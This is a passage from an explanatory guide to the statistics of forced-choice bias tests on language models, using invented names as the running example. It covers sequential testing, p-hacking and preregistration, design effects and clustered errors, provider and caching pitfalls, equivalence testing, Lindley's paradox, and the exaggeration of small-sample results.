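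Because the researcher can choose when to stop, the betting test requires stronger evidence than the fixed test. At 100 trials, the two-sided betting test needs 65 answers for one name, while the fixed test needs 61. But the betting test ends early when the bias is clear. With a true share of 60%, the Dovil gambler reaches 40 after about 190 trials on average. The fixed test uses 194 every time and misses the skew in a fifth of cases. Some betting runs take much longer than average, so a limit on the number of trials reduces the betting test's power.

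The best bet size depends on how strong the bias is. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 are best if the true share is 60%, but they lose money in the long run if it is below about 55%, so a gambler would slowly go broke betting on a real 52% lean. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the bet as results come in. The test stays valid because each bet depends only on earlier answers, and if there is no bias, the expected winnings are zero whatever the bet size. They combine the test with a method for picking informative prompts, and could rank language models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

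The betting test needs even odds on every trial, so it can fail when the order of the names is balanced only over the full run. Suppose the model picks the first option 80% of the time and has no preference between the names. If the first 50 trials all list Dovil first, the gambler's money will typically pass 20 after about 30 trials, and the researcher will stop with a false finding before the order changes. A fixed test of all 100 trials would have balanced this out. The researcher can ensure even odds by drawing the order at random for each trial. If the options have labels, the researcher should draw those at random too.

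### Choosing prompts, exclusions and direction afterwards

The third way to manufacture a finding, which requires no extra pairs or trials, is to make reasonable-looking decisions about the data after seeing how they affect the result.

The earlier count of 60 to 40 in favor of Dovil has a p-value of 0.057. If the researcher drops one Tamek answer as badly formatted, the count becomes 60 of 99 and the p-value falls to 0.044. If the researcher instead claims after seeing the count to have expected Dovil to win, and switches to a one-sided test, the p-value is 0.028. A researcher who always picks the direction after seeing the data will reject the hypothesis of no bias whenever either name gets 59 or more, which happens in 8.9% of batches from a fair chooser.

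The effects of these choices add up. Simmons and colleagues simulated four common kinds of flexibility, including optional stopping and leaving out a condition, and found that combining all four raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. They also used such methods on real data from 20 students and got the impossible result, with a p-value of 0.040, that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

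With language models, researchers have the most freedom in choosing the prompt. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, gave models 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day was lower in calories. No one had tried to change the diary keepers' diets, and the right answer was known to be "Day 2" for about half the pairs. An unscrupulous researcher who wanted to show that a diet programme worked would want the models to answer "Day 2" more often.

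Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations that varied the wording, examples, sampling settings and number of questions per request. They counted a configuration as producing a false finding if "Day 2" got at least 53% of the valid answers. Of the 18 models with usable results, 15 had at least one such configuration. Anyone free to choose the configuration could therefore have appeared to confirm the programme with most of the models, and the published prompt would have looked ordinary.

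### What to write down beforehand

The remedy for after-the-fact choices is preregistration: writing the plan down and depositing a dated copy before collecting the data. For a forced-choice test, the plan has to fix:

- the exact model version, temperature or reasoning effort, and any other settings
- the pairs of options, the full text of every prompt, and how order and labels vary
- the null hypothesis, and the direction if the test is one-sided
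- the number of trials for each version of the prompt, or the rule for stopping
- how to read answers, what counts as invalid, whether to retry, and how many invalid answers would make the test unusable
- the statistical test, the threshold, and which comparisons the correction covers
- the smallest skew that would matter, and how small a skew counts as negligible

In March 2026, following their own advice, Thomas and colleagues registered the datasets, the 11 configurations, the rules for reading and excluding answers, the 50% null hypothesis and the 53% threshold. They retried each invalid answer once, dropped it if the retry was also invalid, and excluded any model with more than half its answers invalid.

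Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't make it strict. A fair coin would meet the threshold used here, 53 heads in 100 tosses, 31% of the time. In the diet task, 44 of the 184 results, or 24%, met it. Only two reached the 59% that a one-sided 5% test would require with 100 valid answers, so most of the 44 could be noise. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately, to catch shifts of about 3 points with only 100 items, and it suited their question of whether a manufactured result would recur. A researcher claiming a real skew would need a much higher threshold or many more trials.

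Preregistration also has a weakness specific to language models. In a study with human participants, the data usually don't exist when the researchers register the plan, but a released model is always available, so a dishonest researcher can run the whole experiment first and register it afterwards. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released later. In their test, seven configurations had produced false findings on the last model before registration, and only one of them did so again on the next. They put the median wait for a new model at about 10 days.

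This doesn't work for someone who needs to know about one particular model, such as a developer who already uses it. The next best protection is to explore freely with spare pairs, register the plan, and then collect new data, keeping the exploratory trials out of it. For claims about names in general, the new data should come from new pairs.

Researchers who have already seen some data can say so. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) registered four hypotheses, an exact test and a Bonferroni level of 0.05/15, and disclosed that the researchers had already seen one model's overall accuracy on two benchmarks. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, published a hash of the predictions before seeing half of the data. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a researcher can keep a plan private and later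 prove that it hasn't changed.

A plan can allow exploration if it separates exploration from testing. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for measuring fairness in language models, registers four hypotheses and treats everything else as exploratory. The report can still include a surprising lean from an unplanned comparison, labelled as something to test next time.

Setting criteria in advance helps check the measurement as well as the result. Before analyzing film preferences, Jee and Shaw required each model to agree with its own majority answer at least 95% of the time when they repeated a question. They also required a correlation above 0.80 between the film rankings from separate runs. All eight models passed, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.93. If a model had failed, they would have had a reason to distrust its results, whether or not they liked those results.

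The plan should also cover what to do if nearly all the answers are the same, which is common in forced choices. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) had registered standard tests of averages, but some of the statistics were undefined because some models gave constant or nearly constant answers. The researchers used other tests where they could, otherwise reported the plain descriptions they had registered for such cases, and listed the changes in the paper. The binomial test still works with 100 identical answers, but log-odds estimates of position and label effects run into the same problem.

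## Why a thousand answers may be far fewer independent observations

A threshold such as 532 out of 1,000 assumes that every answer is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a researcher writes 50 wordings of the question about Dovil and Tamek and asks each one 20 times, randomizing the order of the names each time. The model chooses Dovil in 540 of the 1,000 answers, and the exact binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.012. Whether that p-value is right depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

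The researcher may want to know how the model answers these exact prompts, or how it answers prompts of this kind, including wordings nobody has written yet. Repeated sampling is enough to answer the first question, but the second requires more wordings. A broader claim may also require more pairs of options and more settings.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance in February 2026 that draws the same distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. These two accuracies need different calculations. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing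 significantly on the wider population of questions. NIST wants evaluators to state which accuracy they are reporting.

For a forced choice, the claim determines what counts as one observation.

| Claim | One observation | To strengthen the evidence, add |
|---|---|---|
| This exact prompt gets "Dovil" more often than "Tamek" | one answer | trials |
| The model favours Dovil over Tamek however the question is worded | one wording | wordings |
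| The model favours softer-sounding names | one pair of names | pairs |
| Language models favour softer-sounding names | one model | models |

One fixed prompt is enough when the question is only about that prompt. A developer whose software always sends the same tie-breaking prompt doesn't need to test 50 paraphrases of it. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where a learner only needs to know the answers to the questions on the list.

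*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) advises researchers to define the unit of analysis before the experiment. Treating dependent answers as independent is a common error called pseudoreplication.

### The design effect

The design effect measures how much information dependence costs. It comes from survey research, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers:

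$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per wording, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two answers to the same wording. It equals the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between wordings. If the model chooses Dovil with the same probability under every wording, $\rho$ is 0. If it always answers a given wording the same way, but chooses Dovil for some wordings and Tamek for others, $\rho$ is 1.

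Even a correlation of 0.1 allows large differences between wordings. When the overall split is even, a single answer has a variance of 0.25, so differences between wordings contribute a variance of 0.025, which is a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. One wording might give Dovil 34% of the time and another 66%.

With 20 answers per wording, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information about wordings in general as 1,000/2.9, or about 345, independent answers. The standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of Dovil's share grows by a factor of the square root of 2.9, from 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

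Dovil's 54% is now only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and the p-value rises from 0.012 to about 0.14. If the researcher had used the threshold of 532 for a claim about wordings in general, the false-positive rate would have been about 24% instead of 5%.

For a claim about these 50 wordings alone, the standard error is 1.5 points, slightly less than the binomial figure of 1.6, because the differences between the wordings are part of what the researcher is measuring and don't count as noise. The 54% result is good evidence of a lean across these 50 wordings but weak evidence of a lean across similar ones.

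The same 1,000 calls can be worth very different amounts, depending on how the researcher divides them. The table keeps the correlation at 0.1.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 714 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 | 5.2 points |
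| 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 10 | 15.9 points |

A researcher who asks a question 1,000 times in one wording learns about as much about wordings in general as from 10 independent answers. More trials narrow the usual confidence interval around the result for that one wording, which makes the interval less likely to contain the average over all wordings. If the wordings vary along a normal curve, the interval would contain that average about 45% of the time with 100 trials, but only about 5% of the time with 10,000. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations of language model evaluations. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

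### How large the correlation is in practice

The correlation varies widely between kinds of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on school maths problems, with many versions generated from each template. For the small model tested, the correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. On programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.04.

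Qiu also checked whether the formula could predict the loss of precision. For the maths problems, it predicted that using 10 templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template test used a large part of a limited supply, which made its results unusually precise. A version of the formula that accounts for this predicted 3.49. The original formula is good enough for wordings, since a researcher could write a practically unlimited number of them.

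Nobody has established a typical correlation for choices between invented names, so 0.1 is only an illustration. A researcher can estimate the correlation from a pilot study or from the main study's data.

### Analyses that respect the groups

The simplest analysis is to calculate Dovil's share of the answers for each of the 50 wordings, then run an ordinary t-test of whether those shares average 50%. With a correlation of 0.1, the shares have a standard deviation of about 19 points. Dividing by the square root of 50 gives 2.7 points, the same standard error as before, without having to estimate the correlation. If each wording appears equally often in both orders, averaging also balances out the position effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method whenever a model answers the same question several times.

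Blumer and colleagues did the same with pairs. For claims about features such as soft letters, they counted each of their 200 or so pairs once instead of counting all 20,000 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose the name with more soft letters 53% of the time. That would have been at least five standard errors above 50% if every comparison had counted separately, but it wasn't significant when they counted by pair.

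Precision depends on how much the pairs' averages vary, as well as on the number of pairs. With the same 200 pairs, GPT-5 Mini chose the number shown first 48% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for one of its numbers cancelled out in the first-position share. The averages therefore varied little from pair to pair, which made even this 2-point lean highly significant.

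Clustered standard errors give nearly the same result as averaging when all groups are the same size, and they also work when the sizes differ. The researcher subtracts the overall share from each answer, scored 1 or 0, and adds up the differences within each wording:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers and $D_c$ is the sum for wording $c$. With an overall share of 54%, a wording with 16 Dovil answers out of 20 has a sum of 16 − 10.8 = 5.2. If answers to the same wording tend to lean the same way, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller applied the method to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

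The correction can be larger when each prompt has many replies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that treating replies as independent would inflate the sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

Another option is to resample whole groups, as Chandrahas's software does with repeated answers. A program draws 50 wordings at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 answers to each one it draws. It calculates Dovil's share, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the shares. Resampling single answers instead would repeat the error of treating them as independent.

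Clustered standard errors and resampling both need enough groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level have false-positive rates of 8% to 12%. In Qiu's maths test, resampling templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with 10. With programming tasks from a single project, the intervals never contained the true score, because resampling one group always draws that same group. Widening the ordinary interval by a design effect estimated from other data worked much better, and on the maths test those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

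Answers can also fall into two kinds of groups at once, such as wordings and pairs. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political leanings, used up to 2,700 fictional biographies for each of 116 survey questions. When the researchers clustered by both question and biography, the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

### Mixed-effects models and the sources of variation

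A mixed-effects model estimates how much of the variation comes from each kind of group. In a test of soft letters, for example, it could take this form:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta + w_i + v_j$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that the model picks the softer name when wording $i$ asks about pair $j$, and $\beta$ is the general lean towards softer names. The terms $w_i$ and $v_j$ are the effects of the wording and the pair. The analysis treats them as random draws from two normal distributions and estimates how wide each distribution is. A researcher can add terms for position and labels to the same equation. However, this kind of analysis requires more assumptions, such as that the wording and pair effects are normally distributed.

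Blumer and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to split the variance in win rates among prompts, pairs and a residual that includes sampling noise. The table shows 5 of their 14 combinations of model and option.

| Options | Model | Prompt wording | Pair | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 4.4% | 85.4% |
| Numbers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5% | 9.9% | 70.5% |
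| Names | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Cities | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 27.7% | 71.0% |
| Cities | GPT-5 Mini | 7.1% | 11.0% | 81.9% |

Across all 14, pairs accounted for 3% to 42% of the variance in win rates and the residual for 51% to 92%. These percentages can't go directly into the design-effect formula because they describe win rates, not single answers. In a separate test, results varied more between wordings than sampling noise would explain in 12 of the 14. The two exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash with numbers and Gemini 3 Flash with names.

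The large residuals make wording look unimportant, but the residual shrinks much faster as the test grows. If each of $W$ wordings asks about each of $V$ pairs $R$ times, the variance of the overall average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WVR}$$

where the three $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to wording, pairs and the residual. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and numbers, the published variances are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.036. With 50 wordings, 200 pairs and one result for each combination, the three parts come to 0.0002, 0.000025 and 0.0000036. Wording now accounts for almost nine-tenths of the remaining uncertainty and the residual for less than 2%. Repeating every question a second time would barely change the standard error of 1.5 points, while doubling the number of wordings would cut it to about 1.1.

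### Deciding what to add

Two tests with the same average score can need different kinds of extra data. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On questions about simple tables, the models answered any one question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical validity, they answered each question less consistently, but their scores varied less from question to question. More trials per question would therefore help more with the logic problems, and more questions would help more with the tables.

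Messing recommends running a small pilot that combines several wordings, questions and settings, then fitting a mixed-effects model to find out where the variance comes from. Wording isn't always the main source. When models judged whether other models' replies were safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and the main effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice exam, most of the variance came from the questions. Asking each exam question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the pilot results to allocate the same budget.

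Repeats are useful for comparing individual wordings, for instance to find the ones that favour Dovil most. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, sets the number of repeats at four times the ratio of residual variance to variance between prompts. At that number, 80% of the variance in the prompts' averages reflects real differences between them. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the ratio is 9, so each wording needs 36 answers.

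### Conversations, caches and providers

Repeating a question within one conversation can make the tally more even than independent answers would. In Foster's experiment, each of Gemma 4's ten-answer sequences contained exactly five of each letter. The correlation between answers within such a sequence is −1/9, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × (−1/9) = 0, and the tally doesn't vary between sequences.

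Asking many questions in one conversation can also shift the average answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to give treatment to patient A, to patient B or to one of them at random. The models chose random allocation 83% of the time when all the questions came in one conversation and 64% when each came in a new one. *B-score* (2025) also found that models spread their answers more evenly within one conversation than across separate ones. If a study has to use long conversations, it should count each one as a single observation.

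Some testing software caches replies and returns the saved copy when it receives an identical request, which avoids paying for the same call twice. In a forced-choice test, 1,000 identical requests could then produce one real answer and 999 copies. The intraclass correlation would be 1 and the design effect 1,000, but the unanimous tally would look like an overwhelming preference. The researcher can't detect this from one-word answers, so they should turn the cache off and check that the provider's usage log shows 1,000 calls. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem because it stores only the model's processing of the question, and the model still draws a new answer each time.

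Many companies run the same open-weight model on their own servers, which raises another problem. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that a provider may have compressed or fine-tuned the model it advertises. In Alonso's study, a routing service could send each request to any available provider. According to Crow Tech, 9 providers served DeepSeek v3.2 and 13 served Llama 3.3 70B.

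Alonso found gaps of up to about 8 points between providers of the same model, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Each model gave about 1,200 answers. If six identical providers had each supplied 200 of them, the highest and lowest shares would still differ by about 9 points on average by chance, and the gap would be larger with more providers. Alonso recorded which provider handled each call, but the public files leave out the full log, so outsiders can't check.

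If the routing service picks a provider at random, independently for each call, the answers are independent draws from a mixture of providers and can support a claim about the model as the service delivers it. Runs of calls to the same provider can mislead. If one company handles all the trials with Dovil first and another handles all those with Tamek first, a difference between the companies will look like an effect of order or of the names. Using the same provider for every call avoids this.

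Changes over time can cause the same confusion even with one provider. Żatuchin warns that companies can alter batching, routing or safety layers without changing the model's version number, and recommends comparing results from different time windows. Mixing all versions of the prompt in random order throughout the run also helps, because a change halfway through will then affect them all about equally.

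## How to read a small skew

A model splits two names exactly evenly only if it gives both the same probability, which almost never happens. Suppose the score gap between Dovil and Tamek is 0.02, so that Dovil wins 50.5% of the time. A test with about 78,500 trials of that prompt has an 80% chance of detecting this skew. Nearly any prompt can therefore produce a significant result if the test is large enough. It's more useful to ask how large the skew is and whether it matters for the purpose.

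### Real coins are slightly uneven

Coin tosses aren't perfectly fair either. A physical model predicts that a tossed coin will land with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time, because it wobbles in the air and spends slightly longer with that side up. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this with 350,757 flips by 48 people. The coins landed with their starting side up 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 50.9%. The skew is less than one percentage point, but it is nine standard deviations from an even split. An earlier test with 40,000 flips was ambiguous, because one person got 51.2% and the other 50.1%.

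The side a coin starts on works like a position effect. Heads came up in 50.0% of the flips because the coins started on each side about equally often.

The average also hides differences between people, whose rates ranged from 49% to 60%. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for these differences, the 95% interval became almost three times as wide, at 50.5% to 51.5%.

### Testing whether a skew is small enough

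Suppose a model picks Dovil in 5,200 of 10,000 trials. The skew is 2 percentage points, the 95% interval for the true share is 51% to 53%, and the p-value is about 0.00007. The small p-value is strong evidence that the true share isn't exactly 50%, but it doesn't show that the skew is large enough to matter.

To show that the skew is small, the researcher needs an equivalence band, a range around 50% declared in advance too small to matter. Here it runs from 45% to 55%. An ordinary test assumes that there is no skew and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that the skew is too large to ignore and looks for evidence against that instead. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests:

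1. Assume that the true share is 55%, the top of the band, and calculate the chance of getting 52% or less. The standard error is about 0.5 points, so 52% is six standard errors too low, and the p-value is about one in a billion.
2. Assume that the true share is 45%, the bottom of the band, and calculate the chance of getting 52% or more. This time the result is 14 standard errors too high, and the p-value is even smaller.
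3. If both p-values are below 0.05, conclude that the true share is inside the band.

You can get the same answer faster by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the band. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on its own side. Here it runs from 51.2% to 52.8%, so the skew is real but too small to matter by the researcher's standard.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If the trials came from 100 wordings with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 90% interval would be wider, from 49.3% to 54.7%. It would still fit inside the band, but the skew would no longer differ significantly from zero.

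A skew that differs significantly from zero may still be too small to matter. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, therefore add tests for whether the skew is above or below the band of values considered too small to matter. They conclude that it is outside the band only if the whole 95% confidence interval is outside.

| Dovil answers | 95% interval | Different from 50%? | Compared with a band of 45% to 55% |
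|---|---|---|---|
| 5,030 of 10,000 | 49.3% to 51.3% | not shown | inside |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51.0% to 53.0% | yes | inside |
| 570 of 1,000 | 53.9% to 60.0% | yes | inconclusive |
| 600 of 1,000 | 56.9% to 63.0% | yes | above |
| 11 of 20 | 34.2% to 74.2% | not shown | inconclusive |

The result of 570 out of 1,000 is the easiest to misread. The true share could be only 54%, but people may assume that the skew is large enough to matter because the p-value is about 0.00001.

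### Where the band comes from

The band should depend on what someone will do with the result. Isager and Fitzgerald give the example of a company that tests a sales tactic and decides that a change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales doesn't matter. The company will ban the tactic if sales fall by more than that, require it if they rise by more, and let each branch choose if the change is smaller. If the result is inconclusive, the company will collect more data.

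A developer can work out a band for tie-breaks in a similar way. Suppose the model breaks 1,000 ties a year between two suppliers, and each order earns the winner $20. If the developer considers a gain or loss of up to $1,000 a year unimportant, a supplier can win up to 50 orders more or fewer than half, so the band is 45% to 55%.

When a researcher has no practical or theoretical basis for a band, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. This makes sense when participants are expensive, but it is a weak justification with language models, because another thousand trials cost little. Whatever the reason for the band, the band should be set in the plan, like the threshold.

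Confirming that the true share lies in a narrow band around 50% takes many trials. If the true share is exactly 50%, about 860 trials give an 80% chance of confirming that it lies between 45% and 55%. For a band of 49% to 51%, the same chance requires about 21,400 trials. With 100 trials, even an exact 50/50 split fails the test for the wider band, because its 90% interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

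### Why 11 of 20 doesn't show neutrality

A result of 11 out of 20 looks even, but it is weak evidence that the model is neutral. The p-value is 0.82, and the 95% interval runs from 34% to 74%, so the model could be neutral or strongly favour either name. A model that picks Dovil 70% of the time will still give 11 or fewer Dovil answers in 11% of batches of 20, and it will reach the significance threshold of 15 in only 42%.

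Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them concluded this from a non-significant result.

The distribution behind the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples can also be used to calculate the probability that the model's true rate of choosing an option is close to 50%. The calculation starts with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then updates on the data. If the model chooses an option 11 times out of 20, the probability that the true rate is between 45% and 55% is only 33%, but if it chooses the option 5,200 times out of 10,000, the probability is practically 100%.

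### Comparing "exactly even" with "any rate"

A p-value measures how badly the data fit an even split, but not whether another explanation fits better. A Bayes factor compares two explanations by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. Take "the rate is exactly 50%" and "any rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely". Under the second, all counts from 0 to $n$ are equally likely, so each has a probability of $1/(n+1)$. The Bayes factor in favour of an even split is therefore

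$$BF = \frac{\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n}{1/(n+1)}$$

If a model chooses each option half the time, the probability of exactly 60 choices of one option in 100 trials is 0.0108. If its rate of choosing that option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability is 0.0099. The ratio is 1.1, so the evidence is about balanced. For 5,100 of 10,000, the two probabilities are 0.00108 and 0.0001, so the data favour an even split by about 11 to 1. Yet the p-value for 5,100 is about 0.047, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would reject an even split.

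Both counts are exactly two standard deviations above half. The p-value depends almost entirely on this distance, which is why it is similar in both cases (0.057 and 0.047). The Bayes factor also depends on the number of trials. If $z$ is the distance from half in standard deviations, then in large samples

$$BF \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\; e^{-z^2/2}$$

With $z$ fixed, 100 times as many trials make the Bayes factor ten times as large. This is because only rates between about 50% and 52% fit a count of 5,100 well, and they make up just 2% of the rates the alternative allows. An even split fits the count rather badly, but most other rates fit far worse.

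This conflict is known as Lindley's paradox, after the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows that Harold Jeffreys had already made it central to his theory of testing in the 1930s. Jeffreys saw it as a reason not to use the same threshold, in standard errors, for every sample size.

### The objection about the prior

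Critics object that the 11 to 1 depends on an arbitrary prior, the assumption about which rates were plausible before seeing the data. The choice of prior mattered for a Belgian euro coin that came up heads 140 times in 250 spins in 2002. A statistics lecturer told a newspaper that it looked "very suspicious". Hamaker, in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the "Unfair" Euro Coin*, presents an analysis by the physicist David MacKay. The p-value was 0.064, but the data favoured a fair coin by 2 to 1 over an alternative in which every rate was equally likely. With priors more concentrated around 50%, the data favoured a biased coin, but by no more than 2 to 1.

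The same calculation for Dovil shows how much the choice of alternative matters.

| Alternative to "exactly even" | 60 of 100 | 5,100 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rate from 0% to 100% | 1.1 to 1 for even | 10.8 to 1 for even |
| Any rate from 45% to 55% | 1.5 to 1 for a skew | 1.1 to 1 for even |
| A rate close to 51% | 1.5 to 1 for a skew | 5.3 to 1 for a skew |
| Exactly the observed rate | 7.5 to 1 for a skew | 7.4 to 1 for a skew |

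The objection is right that 11 to 1 isn't a fixed property of the data, but the rows are answers to different questions, so they should differ. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, argues that a Bayes factor needs a realistic alternative, because a sufficiently vague one will lose to the null hypothesis whatever the data. The third row uses the alternative from the coin-flip study, where Bartoš and colleagues could base it on the physical prediction of 51%. A researcher testing a model could base the alternative on results from similar pairs and report how the Bayes factor changes with other priors.

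The last row gives the strongest evidence for bias that any choice of prior could produce. It uses the alternative that fits best, chosen after seeing the data, and the evidence still favors bias by only about 7 to 1. A p-value just under 0.05 is therefore weaker evidence than many people assume.

The "exactly even" hypothesis can stand for a narrow range around 50%, as *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out. This answers another objection, that a model's two probabilities are almost never equal. With a range of 49.9% to 50.1%, a result of 5,100 out of 10,000 still favors the near-even hypothesis by about 11 to 1.

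More data would settle the conflict. If the true rate is 51%, the researcher can expect about 20,400 Dovil answers in 40,000 trials, which would favour a skew over an even split by 19 to 1, even under the widest alternative. For many purposes, though, the researcher doesn't need to settle it. The 90% interval for 5,100 of 10,000 is 50.2% to 51.8%, so a developer who chose a band of 45% to 55% can treat the model as even whichever hypothesis is right.

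### Why small studies exaggerate

If a test counts a skew as significant only when the model picks one option at least 61 times in 100 trials, any slight skew it detects will look larger than it is, and may appear to favor the wrong option. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant result that exaggerates the effect a Type M error, for magnitude, and one in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign.

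Suppose the true share for Dovil is 52%. In batches of 100 trials, Dovil gets 61 or more answers 4.4% of the time and 39 or fewer 0.6% of the time. A result is therefore significant 5% of the time, and about one in eight of those results (0.6 out of 5.0) wrongly suggests that the model favours Tamek. The table below repeats the calculation for larger tests.

| Trials | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results in the wrong direction | Average size of a significant skew |
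|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 12% | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 23% | 0.2% | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 98% | practically none | 2.0 points |

At 100 trials, significant results exaggerate the 2-point skew about sixfold on average. The confidence interval formula doesn't correct for this, because the exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant results.

Gelman and Carlin examine a study of nearly 3,000 people that reported an 8-percentage-point difference in how often attractive and less attractive parents had daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study this size would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would be about eight times too large on average. They find that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is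 below 50%, and estimates in the wrong direction when it is below 10%.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, doubts that these calculations are useful and prefers to report the critical effect size, the smallest effect that could have been significant. This is easy to calculate. For 100 trials it is 11 points, so readers can see that no significant result could have measured a 2-point skew accurately. Gelman replied that Type S and M calculations help people understand what goes wrong when they select results by significance. The critical effect size needs no guess about the true skew, but it doesn't show how often the direction will be wrong.

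The problem is especially serious when a researcher tests many pairs and picks out the most lopsided. In Alonso's study, each model gave at most 20 answers per pair without context, so one option needed at least 75% of the answers for a single result to be significant. If a pair chosen this way is tested again, the skew will probably be smaller, and the new trials alone give the fairer estimate.

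### When a small skew matters

Whether a 2-point skew matters depends on the use. A 52% share for Dovil is negligible for a control in a study that finds large skews, such as Jee and Shaw's test of film preferences. If someone asks the model to break 100 ties, Dovil gets about two extra wins, much less than the variation chance would produce.

If a service breaks 10 million ties a year, the same 52% gives Dovil 5.2 million orders and Tamek 4.8 million. At $20 per order, Dovil earns $8 million more than Tamek. If the developer wants neither supplier to gain or lose more than $1,000 a year, the band must now be only 0.0005 percentage points on either side of 50%. Testing whether a model meets that standard would take tens of billions of trials, so letting a random-number generator break the ties is far easier.

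A small advantage can also build up when an option has to win several times. In a knockout contest with ten rounds, an option with a 52% chance of winning each round is 1.48 times as likely to win the contest as one with a 50% chance, because $(0.52/0.50)^{10} = 1.48$.

A small skew can matter even in a single decision if the stakes are high. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knows a coin's starting side would gain $19 on average from 1,000 one-dollar bets, compared with the casino's $27 from similar bets at single-zero roulette. If a coin flip either doubled or eliminated a $5 million prize, as on one television show, the same advantage would be worth $95,000. They recommend hiding the starting side when a coin decides something important.

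## When a skew shows a systematic preference

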